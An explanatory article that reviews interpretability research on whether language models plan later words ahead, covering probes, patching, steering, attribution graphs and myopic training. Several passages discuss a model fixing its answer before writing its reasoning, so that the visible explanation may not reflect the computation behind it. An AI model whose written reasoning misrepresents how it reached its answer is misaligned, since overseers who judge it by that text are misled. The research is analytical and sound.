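# Evidence that language models and game-playing networks plan ahead, and what it means for rewarding reasoning steps

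## What planning ahead means inside a neural network, and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Its developers train it mainly to predict the next token of existing text, which does not explicitly require it to work out where a sentence is heading. Researchers have nonetheless found cases in which a model represents a later word before it writes the words that lead there. Similarly, some game-playing networks, such as the chess network Leela, represent future moves and use them to choose the present one. Researchers usually call this planning, a term that describes where information is held in a network and what effect it has, without implying intention or awareness.

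Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some training methods reward the individual steps. If a network has largely determined its answer before it writes the first step, these rewards may teach it something other than what the developers intended. Checking whether this happens requires examining internal computation that does not appear in the text.

### How a transformer writes a sentence

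Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into a sequence of tokens and, at each token's position, builds up a vector (a long list of numbers) through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

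The network uses multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) to process information within a single position and attention to move information between positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this division. In these models, later positions can read from earlier ones, but not the reverse. Attention consists of many heads, each with its own pattern of which earlier positions to read. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

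Each cycle can draw on the hidden states at earlier positions as well as the visible tokens, because those states stay available to attention. If the network computed something about the end of a line while processing its beginning, later positions can use it. Any plan that isn't written in the text has to be stored in these hidden states.

### Choosing the last word first

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" and had it add a second line that rhymed. It continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The model could have written whatever followed naturally and looked for a rhyme only at the last position, which Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) call improvisation in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Or it could have planned, by settling on "trick" around the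 end of the first line and 
choosing "enduring every" to lead up to it. The best-known report of planning concerns a couplet ending in "rabbit" by Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A finished couplet reads the same either way, so the text alone can't show whether the model planned.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, restate the second account as two conditions. Both concern a model that has read n tokens and has an internal representation of some token or concept t.

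- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes in between.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning words that prepare a place for it.

In forward planning, an early hidden state influences which word the model produces later. In backward planning, that planned word influences the words the model produces before it. Hanna and Ameisen use the term "latent planning" only when both conditions hold. The planning is latent in that the model never spells it out.

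Maar and colleagues use the same two terms but define forward planning more loosely. They define it as creating, at earlier positions, representations that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. Only "successful" planning, which they define separately, also requires that the representations play a causal part in producing the goal token and that the words in between make it more likely. A representation that encodes the coming word but has no part in producing it would therefore count as forward planning under their definition but not under Hanna and Ameisen's. In what follows, forward planning has the stricter, causal sense. Maar and colleagues also usefully allow a plan to cover only a property of the word. For example, a network might represent the sound "-ick" at the end of the first line without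 yet representing "trick".

### Why a predictable word need not be a planned one

Hanna and Ameisen argue that being able to decode a later word from an early hidden state is not enough to show that the model planned it, though earlier work often treated it as evidence of planning. They give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A good decoder could read many future tokens from its hidden states, but the task needs no planning because each number follows from the one before it. The same is true of a model that always repeats one token.

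In their other example, a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues "is Austin". The model may well already represent Austin at the position of "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would meet the condition for forward planning. Backward planning would require that the Austin representation also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely because one can predict "is" without knowing the capital of Texas. By contrast, in a sentence that continues "is an accountant", the choice between "a" and "an" does depend on the noun that follows.

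For some purposes, a word fixed several tokens in advance matters even if the second condition is not met. If a model has fixed its answer to a sum before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning did not determine the answer, whether or not the model shaped it to suit. But only backward planning lets the future word affect the text that comes before it. Since one condition can hold without the other, it is useful to test them separately.

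### Reading a hidden state with a probe

The simplest test uses a probe, a small predictor trained to read some property from a network's hidden states. To look for a planned word, researchers collect hidden states from the end of many prompts, record which word the model later wrote, and train the probe to predict that word from the hidden state. If the probe does well on prompts that were not in its training data, the hidden states contain information about the later word, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information.

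*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe can recover information a network doesn't need for its task. The study trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes were then tested for tense on other sentences, where guessing would score 50%. They scored between 78% and 83%, about the same as for networks trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a further experiment on the full data, probes of networks that started with random vectors scored only 60% to 63%. These were recurrent and bag-of-words networks, so the figures may not carry over to transformers, but the logical point does.

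### Changing a hidden state by patching

To find out what a piece of information does, researchers change it and watch the output. In activation patching, they replace an activation, such as a hidden state, with one saved from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace a single activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with its saved counterpart, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows at which layers the landmark affects the output. Both prompts are about a location and have the same language and grammar, so differences in these cannot cause the shift.

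Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the original activation was necessary. Neither result implies the other. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting just one changes nothing, and a researcher who tries only that will wrongly dismiss both. Restoring just one also has no effect when the behaviour needs both.

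Hanna and Ameisen used patching to check the kind of probe that others had taken as evidence of planning. They gave several open models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe could use the hidden states at the prompt's last token to predict which of four common animals would appear. For Meta's Llama-3 8B, it reached F1 scores (a measure combining precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in all layers but the first. The researchers then paired prompts that had led to different animals and copied the last-token activations from one prompt into the other, at every layer at once. The animal from the source prompt replaced the original one in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change.

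This is good evidence against inferring a plan from the probe's accuracy, but weaker evidence that the model made no early choice. The patch left every other position in the prompt unchanged, so the model could still use cues about the animal from those positions when producing later tokens. Hanna and Ameisen note that several representations might be involved, and that Llama-3 responded to the patch more than the other models did. Their better argument against planning here is that the surrounding text was generic. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many animals.

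Redundancy can make patching understate a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, attention heads that do little until a researcher disables another head, and then take over part of its work. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important component looked less than a third as important as it was. Patching also finds only what differs between the chosen prompts, so comparing two couplets with the same rhyme would not show where a model stores its rhymes.

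### Steering, and the trouble with unnatural states

Steering adds a chosen vector to a hidden state while the model is generating. Maar and colleagues built theirs from averages. To turn a couplet rhyming on "-ing" into one rhyming on "-ight", they took 85 opening lines for each rhyme and computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average hidden state for "-ight" lines − average hidden state for "-ing" lines)

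with both averages taken at the same layer and at the same place, either the last word of the line or the line break after it. They added the vector at that one position only and let the model write on undisturbed. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The new ending is evidence of forward planning, since a change at the end of the first line altered a word several tokens later in a predictable way. The new middle of the line suggests backward planning but does not establish it, because almost any disturbance will change some words. So Maar and colleagues added a regeneration test. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word from the rest. If the model completes "Soaring above bathed in a golden"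 with an "-ight" word more often than it does lines written for other rhymes, then the middle of the line leads towards the rhyme. This comes close to measuring what Hanna and Ameisen mean by a context that licenses a word.

The typical problem with steering is that it may put the network in a hidden state it would never produce by itself, where its behaviour may not reveal much about how it normally works. The 2025 paper *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that many kinds of intervention, including patching, push hidden states outside their natural range. In some of its constructed examples, the intervention activates a dormant pathway and still produces exactly the behaviour the researcher had predicted, so a successful steering result can also be misleading.

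One response is to move hidden states only along paths the network uses. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) contrasts ordinary steering, which moves in a straight line between two activations, with a version that follows the curved surface on which natural activations lie. Maar and colleagues use a more modest check, comparing regeneration rates with and without steering. If steered lines lead to their rhyme about as well as unsteered ones, the vector probably hasn't just disrupted the network.

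### Features and attribution graphs

Patching a whole hidden state changes everything stored in it at once. To work with single concepts, researchers look for features, directions in a model's activations that tend to stand for one thing each. Individual neurons seldom serve, because most respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to re-express the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. A sparse autoencoder does this by reconstructing the activations it receives. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, in two steps:

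z = f(Wh + b), predicted output = Vz + c

Here h is the MLP's input, f is a simple nonlinear function, and W, b, V and c are learned in training. Each entry of z is one feature, and the matching column of V is the direction the feature writes into the residual stream. The transcoders in Hanna and Ameisen's study had 163,840 features per layer. People name a feature, sometimes wrongly, by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at first thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding the digits 6 and 9.

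Features allow a sharper steering test. Under Nainani and colleagues' definition, a model is planning a later token if a feature active at an early position meets two requirements. The feature's direction must promote that token, ranking it among the top few in the vocabulary. Subtracting the direction at the early position must also change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the planned one, and remove the planned token from the output. The definition requires causal effects throughout, but it does not require that the original words in between led towards the target, so it is laxer than Hanna and Ameisen's second condition. Nainani and colleagues use a "can't say" category for planned words that already occur in the prompt and for steering that produces nonsense. The second exclusion catches only visible damage, so a fluent output from an unnatural hidden state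 would pass.

An attribution graph is a proposed map of how a model gets from prompt to output. Its nodes are mainly the active features, the prompt's tokens and the candidate outputs, and its edges record how much each node directly raised or lowered another. Ameisen and colleagues drew one for a small 18-layer model completing "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph had two main paths, one from "plays" and "sport" that promoted sports in general, and one from the player's name that promoted basketball in particular. When they suppressed either group of features in the real model, the effect on "basketball" was large and the effect on the other group was comparatively small, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

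The second step is necessary because a graph is best treated as a detailed hypothesis. It describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for the MLPs, and the replacement may reach the same output as the original by different means. Run by itself, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of the test prompts. For a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but these appear in the graph as error nodes that nobody can interpret. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over the layers after that.

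The method also freezes the attention patterns to keep the arithmetic linear, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. This matters for planning because a plan held at the end of one line reaches the next line through attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that activate after the letter B, but left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues have since extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of the features that produce them.

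## Reading later words from a single hidden state

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the open model GPT-J-6B writes "New York City". The hidden state at "in" must contain enough information to predict "New". Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked in *Future Lens* whether the same vector also contains information about "York" and "City", which come two and three tokens after "in".

### Four decoders for one vector

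GPT-J has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. Pal and colleagues tried four ways of reading later tokens from the hidden state at a single position and layer. Two were linear. The first mapped the state directly to a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. The second estimated the last-layer hidden state one or more positions later, then used GPT-J's own final step to convert that estimate into scores.

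The third decoder was a form of activation patching. The researchers ran GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaced the hidden state at its last token with the state from the original text, at the same layer. If the model then wrote "New York City", the transplanted state must have supplied what it needed, since nothing in the new prompt is about an arena. A generic prompt may be a poor way of drawing the information out, though, so the fourth decoder replaced its wording with ten trained vectors, with a separate set for each layer. GPT-J's own weights stayed fixed. Training adjusted the ten vectors to minimise

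KL( prediction from learned prompt + transplanted state + tokens written since, prediction from original text + tokens written since )

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

The researchers tested the decoders at 1,000 positions in the Pile, the collection of text on which GPT-J was trained. For comparison, they used a bigram model, which predicts a token from the frequencies of adjacent pairs. The bigram model correctly predicted the token two places ahead 20.1% of the time. The learned prompt reached over 48% at its best layer. The linear decoders were also more accurate than the bigram model, but by a much smaller margin.

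Accuracy fell only slowly with distance. For names of several tokens, the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% at two, three and four tokens ahead, which Pal and colleagues describe as similar to or slightly below the figures for tokens in general. The decline is slow partly because the decoder, as the formula above shows, predicts each token from the earlier ones as well as the transplanted state. When it has to find "City", it already has "New York". The scores therefore measure how much the state helps to continue a phrase, which is easier than reading the whole phrase from the state at once.

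The choice of test positions also raised accuracy, because Pal and colleagues kept only those where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Even within this set, accuracy at two tokens ahead rose from 26% where GPT-J's confidence in the next token was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. In one of their examples, a state in a late layer at "Marty McFly from" yields "Back to the Future". A model that has memorised a film title can produce it one token at a time without planning, and Pal and colleagues don't call their result planning. Ma and Rui later found that, on ordinary text, probes did no better than a word-frequency baseline by eight tokens ahead.

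### Why later tokens show up in the middle layers

With the learned prompt, accuracy for the token two places ahead was highest at layer 14, halfway through the network, while accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer. Pal and colleagues conclude that information about later tokens is mainly in the middle layers.

A plausible architectural reason is that the network uses the last layer's output only to compute next-token scores. Later positions can't read that output, because attention at each layer reads what the layer below produced. Information about "York" would therefore be useless in the last layer's output, but from a middle layer it could still reach the positions where the model will need it.

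The same fact makes the experiment harder to interpret. A state transplanted into the last layer can change the next token but has no route to any later position, and one transplanted slightly lower has only a few layers through which to reach later positions. Accuracy for later tokens would therefore fall towards the top of the network even if the information were still there. Probes don't have this limitation because they read a state directly, and Hanna and Ameisen's animal probe on Llama-3 8B worked about equally well in every layer but the first. The middle-layer peak is best taken as showing where transplanting can recover a later token, though the token may be represented in a wider range of layers.

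### Predicting properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead by training probes to predict six properties of a complete answer from hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

| Property | What the probe predicts | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens in the answer | Correlation of 0 |
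| Reasoning steps | Number of steps in a solution to a maths problem | Correlation of 0 |
| Character | Which of four animals a story will introduce | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | Which of five options the model will choose after explaining | 20% |
| Answer confidence | Whether the chosen option will be correct | 50% |
| Factual consistency | Whether the model's verdict on a statement will match the truth | 50% |

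The models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. They beat chance on all six properties, even when trained on one set of questions and tested on another, such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, followed by the harder MATH. The probes did better on fine-tuned models than on base models, especially at predicting length and number of steps, and better on larger models within the same family. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were far less accurate than the probes.

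Chance is a weak baseline for some of these properties. Anyone who reads "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" can guess that the answer will run to a few paragraphs. A better test of whether the hidden state contains a plan for the length would compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the text of the question. A model also can't plan to get a medical question about median nerve damage wrong, so a probe that predicts whether answers will be correct is more likely to be detecting how hard the question is, or how familiar the subject is to the model.

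The multiple-choice result matters most for reasoning traces. The prompt told the model to explain first and then choose, so a probe that predicts the choice before the explanation suggests that the explanation didn't determine it. A probe with around 32 hidden units could hardly work out the answer to a commonsense question by itself, so the model had probably done much of that work already.

Dong and colleagues added examples to their data by cutting answers off a few tokens before the revealing word and taking the hidden state there. Their description of how they divided the data implies that the test sets included such examples too. Some of the states behind the multiple-choice scores would then come from after most of the explanation, when the choice is much easier to predict. A separate experiment tracked accuracy through the answer and found it high at the start, lower in the middle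 and high again near the end, but it covered only the animals and the correctness of medical answers. The evidence that the models had chosen an option before they began to explain is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

For the animals, Hanna and Ameisen avoided this complication by probing only the last token of the prompt, and their results for Llama-3 8B were close to the originals. But the result was less general than it had seemed, since among the Qwen3 models they added, only the 8B and 32B versions had F1 scores near 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5. In their patching test, copying in another prompt's hidden states changed the animal at all in fewer than 30% of cases.

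That is a serious objection to calling the animal a plan. It doesn't settle the question for the other five properties, which Hanna and Ameisen did not patch. The answer to a factual question may depend on a single early state even if the choice between a fox and a rabbit does not. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the states they probed influence the answer, and call this the main problem for further work.

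### Decoding the next paragraph

A probe for one property detects only that property, which the researcher has to choose in advance. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole paragraph's content as text. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generate roughly a million documents and took the hidden states at the blank lines between paragraphs, where the next paragraph is about to begin.

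Their first decoder needs no training. It gives a second copy of the model a prompt with only a blank line and replaces the hidden states there with the saved ones at every layer. The copy then generates up to 128 tokens. The second decoder is a linear map trained on 100,000 examples. It takes the contributions of the last 12 layers and predicts a vector of 1,024 numbers that summarises the coming paragraph. SONAR, a separate model that converts text to such vectors and back, then turns the prediction into sentences.

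The researchers used a similarity score to compare each decoded paragraph with the real one. A copy of the model given only a blank line scored 0.20 on average. The transplant scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. A copy given the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the hidden state was about as informative as those five tokens. When the model rewrote the paragraph with the whole document in view, it scored 0.82.

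Both methods recovered the subject much better than the details. A language model judged 76% of the linear map's paragraphs to be in at least a related field to the original, against 4% for the blank prompt. Only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs shared details with some supporting facts. The transplant did worse on subject, at 43%, but better on details, at 15%. In one example, the original paragraph described the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto. The linear map produced a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne, and the transplant produced a template with gaps for the year, the place and the field.

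Much of this information may be about the whole document. The prompts named the topics to cover, and Pochinkov and colleagues used no baseline that shows how well one could guess the next paragraph's subject from the earlier text alone. A state that recorded only "this is about a poetry conference" would be enough to predict the subject well but not the details, which is the pattern they found.

Their experiment on timing gives a partial answer. They gave Gemma 2 9B pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture, and transplanted its states from each token around the break. Over 20 pairs, average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. The state at the blank line thus reflects what comes next and not just the general subject, but this information appears very late. Almost nothing about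 the second paragraph could be decoded from the states while Gemma was finishing the first.

Inserting a blank line early sometimes brought the next topic forward. Similarity was 0.45 with one placed five tokens before the real break, but this didn't happen in general. To find which layers mattered, the researchers used two versions of a prompt that asked for a paragraph on cleaning a house and then one on either kidney disease or monster trucks. They combined the lower layers' states from one version with the upper layers' states from the other. Layers 25 to 35 of the 42-layer model had the most influence on which topic the transplant produced.

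The method recovered little about whole documents. The researchers trained a linear map to predict an outline of the full answer from the hidden state just after the prompt. The predicted outlines got the subject at least vaguely right in 61% of cases, but only 24% shared even one detail with the real outline. For an article on the discovery of *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about three and a half feet tall, the predicted outline began with the "discovery of small-scale dinosaurs".

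### Decoded words that never appear

These decoders look for text that the model went on to write. Anthropic researchers took a different approach in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens finds the words that a hidden state tends to make a model produce, now or later, averaged over many contexts. For each layer they computed

J = average of ∂(last-layer state at position t′) / ∂(hidden state at position t)

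over 1,000 prompts and all positions t′ from t onwards. The derivative describes how a small change in the hidden state alters the last-layer state at the same position and at later ones. Multiplying a hidden state by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the words "halfway" and "done" ranked highly while it counted, though neither was in the prompt or the output. In the last few layers, the next token ranked highest instead, much as in GPT-J. Suppressing the representations the lens picks out left the model fluent but made it worse at complex internal reasoning, so these representations affect what the model computes.

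As the "halfway" example shows, a word read from a hidden state may describe how far the task has progressed rather than be a word the model plans to write, so finding such a word is not enough to show planning.

### How much of the work the decoder does

Dong and colleagues had their models always pick the highest-scoring token, so the prompt determined the entire answer. A predictor powerful enough to imitate the model could therefore work out every later word from the prompt's text alone. Predicting later words from a hidden state is evidence of planning only if the predictor does little of the computation itself. Linear maps and small probes meet this condition fairly well.

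Transplanting a hidden state does not show that the later words were already in it, because the decoder is a whole language model. The state taken from "Madison Square Garden is located in" might contain little beyond the arena's name and the fact that a place comes next, and the second run could work out "New York City" from that. The experiment would then show only that the state holds enough information for GPT-J to produce the phrase.

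The poor outlines from Llama are also ambiguous. They could mean that the model had no outline, or that the information was spread over several positions or stored in a form that a linear map can't read. Pochinkov and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because the next topic appeared so late in Gemma, but Gemma is a different model and was writing two short paragraphs.

Predictions from a hidden state can be useful even if the state does not cause what they predict. Dong and colleagues suggest using predicted length to allocate computing power, and stopping answers early when a probe predicts they will be wrong. Planning requires the hidden state to affect later output, but demonstrating that effect would still not explain how the information got there. Training may have led the model to store it for later positions, which researchers call pre-caching. Or it may be there because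 it helps predict the next token and happens to be useful later, which they call breadcrumbs.

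## Does training make a model prepare for later words?

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed the ideas of pre-caching and breadcrumbs and a way to tell them apart. Pre-cached information may be irrelevant to the next token, whereas breadcrumbs always help predict it.

### Where the training signal comes from

During training, each next-token prediction has a loss, which is larger when the model gave the correct token a lower probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, using gradients, which describe how the loss would change if a weight or a hidden state changed slightly.

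Let hᵢ be a hidden state at position i, and ℓⱼ the loss on the token that the model predicts at position j. Since attention reads only from earlier positions, hᵢ can affect the predictions at its own position and later ones. The training signal that reaches it is therefore

∂(total loss)/∂hᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ + Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂hᵢ, summed over all j > i

The term ∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ trains hᵢ to carry information that helps predict the next token. The sum over later positions trains it to carry information that helps predict the tokens after that, which can teach a model to pre-cache. So ordinary training also shapes each hidden state for its later uses, even though each loss measures the prediction of only one next token. Wu and colleagues write the same sum for the weights by treating each position as if it had its own copy of them.

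Myopic training tests for pre-caching by keeping only the j = i term of the sum. Later positions can still use earlier hidden states, but no gradient flows back from later positions to earlier ones, so training doesn't reward computation at one position for helping later ones. Any benefit a myopic model gets from earlier positions should therefore come from breadcrumbs. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. It measures how much pre-caching helps for a given architecture and kind of text.

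### What models lose under myopic training

Wu and colleagues first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position n, a two-layer transformer receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. It has to output

- xₙ if the switch is off
- sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if the switch is on

The current output never depends on the sine of the current number. But if a model computes each sine as the number arrives, it only has to add ten stored values when the switch is on, instead of computing all ten sines at once.

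The ordinary models nearly solved the task. Their loss, divided by p, was between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic models. Always answering zero would give a value of 1.26. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary models' hidden states after the first layer. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation. The ordinary models pre-cached even when p was 0.01 and any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being used.

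Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache, but doing so helped much less on ordinary text. The researchers trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the ordinary model's improvement from reading them.

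Wu and colleagues also trained a model that took its hidden states for earlier positions from the already trained ordinary model. This model could use all its computation to predict the next token, yet its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Any preparation for later tokens therefore reduced the ordinary model's next-token accuracy very little. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

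The gap grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. This is consistent with the finding that rhyme planning becomes more common in larger models. However, the researchers fine-tuned existing Pythia models instead of training new ones, so the myopic versions started from weights produced by ordinary training. Part of their higher loss could come from adapting to the new training method. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, too short to show whether a model prepares for its next paragraph.

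The gap was much larger for multiplication. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, the ordinary model got 99% of products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number exactly right, while the myopic model got 26%. When the researchers padded five-digit numbers with extra zeros, the ordinary model improved, but the myopic model's accuracy at multiplying two of them fell from 39% to 5%. Predicting another zero takes almost no computation, so the ordinary model was probably using those positions to work on the product. A token's text can therefore reveal little about the computation at its position, and a method that judges reasoning by its text may miss that computation.

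### Features that don't help with the next token

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, which complicates the choice between pre-caching and breadcrumbs. If a computation is useful at one position, training may cause the network to perform it at others where it has no use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, therefore divide the gradient into three parts, relative to one hidden state:

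- **Direct:** the signal that passes through this state from the loss on the next token.
- **Pre-cached:** the signal that passes through this state from losses at later positions.
- **Shared:** the signal that does not pass through this state, but changes the weights that compute it.

The researchers separate these by blocking the gradient at the chosen state. The gradient that remains is the shared part, and they divide the blocked part according to which position's loss produced it. To trace a feature's origin, they train a network, find the feature with a linear probe, and retrain the network from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. At each step of the second run, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its final form.

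They applied this to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Such networks represent the whole board, including pieces that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those pieces, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.7 to 2.7. The pre-cached contribution was small but positive (0.6 to 3.1), and the shared contribution was larger (2.9 to 9.9). These figures, which come from one trained network, suggest that a model can hold information it doesn't need for the next token mainly because it needs the same kind of information at other positions.

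Rofin and colleagues also trained small four-layer models on children's stories. The ordinary models reached an average loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29, a gap about six times as large as the one for the much larger GPT-2 model. Pre-caching therefore doesn't depend on size alone, although these models trained for only 1,000 steps and some of the gap may reflect slower learning. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked how far into the story a token was.

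Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers used an approximation. They removed one feature at a time at a position where it was highly active and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the KL divergence. They then computed

Q = total change in predictions for later tokens ÷ change in the prediction for the next token

A high Q suggests that a feature is mainly pre-cached, and a low Q suggests that it is mainly direct. One feature for class and method definitions in code had a Q of about 13,700, while a feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011.

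The researchers then trained linear maps to predict, from a hidden state, tokens up to five places beyond the next one, much as *Future Lens* did. If pre-caching explained why such predictions work, the maps should rely most on features with a high Q. Instead, their reliance on a feature correlated negatively with its Q at every distance. Rofin and colleagues conclude that pre-cached features contribute less to predicting later tokens than direct features do. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning.

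The result is good evidence about why one can decode later tokens from hidden states in ordinary text. It is weaker evidence about planning, partly because the researchers measured each feature where it was most active. A feature for "rabbit" is likely to be most active just before the word itself, so it would have a low Q even if the model occasionally used it a whole line earlier to prepare a rhyme. A linear map trained on general text would also give little weight to a plan that appears only in poems. Q describes the finished model, so it can't show which part of the gradient produced a feature earlier in training.

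A more basic problem is that planning a later word can also help predict the next one. In "is an accountant", a model that already represents "accountant" at "is" can better predict "an", so even myopic training could teach it to do so. This representation is a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definitions, yet it could meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. Hanna and Ameisen note that some earlier work, including Wu and colleagues', concerns representations that don't help predict the next token. Evidence for breadcrumbs is therefore evidence against models storing information only for later positions, but it leaves open whether a later word influences the words before it.

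### Why next-token training can fail to teach planning

Even when the next token depends on a later one, a model may not learn to work out the later one first. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed this with a simple path-finding task. A star graph has a central node with several separate paths leading out of it. The model reads the connections in random order, then the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. For example:

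- **Connections:** 2→8, 7→3, 9→4, 7→5, 3→9, 5→2
- **Start and goal:** 7 and 8
- **Correct answer:** 7, 5, 2, 8

The only difficult choice is the first step, to either 3 or 5. Working backwards from 8 makes it easy, since only 2 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 2, and only 7 leads to 5. A model that solves the task this way has to find the rest of the path before it writes the first step.

In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. When it predicts 2, the text already contains 5, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 5 and copy the other end. This rule works for every node except the first one after the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

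Once the model has learned the copying rule, its losses on the later nodes and their gradients are close to zero. The sum over later positions then carries little information about the path, so the model has to learn the backward search from the loss on the first step alone. That loss does not reward a partly correct method. If the search takes l operations and the model could learn any of C candidates for each, there are Cˡ combinations to try. One wrong operation usually makes the answer wrong, so the model has little to guide it towards the right combination.

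The researchers trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a Mamba network, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 examples. All three found the correct path 48% to 50% of the time on graphs with two paths and 19% to 20% of the time on graphs with five. That is about what random guessing would achieve, although the models had fitted their training examples perfectly. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that path to its end more than 95% of the time on graphs with up to ten paths, whether or not it led to the goal.

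Two changes to the training showed that the models could do more. When they had to write the path backwards from the goal, all three scored over 99% on the five-path graphs, because each step was then a simple lookup. The second change replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless dummy token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then scored 99% on the five-path graphs, and it first learned to predict the nodes nearest the goal. But it failed completely on graphs with two paths of length 20, and the smaller models failed on nearly everything.

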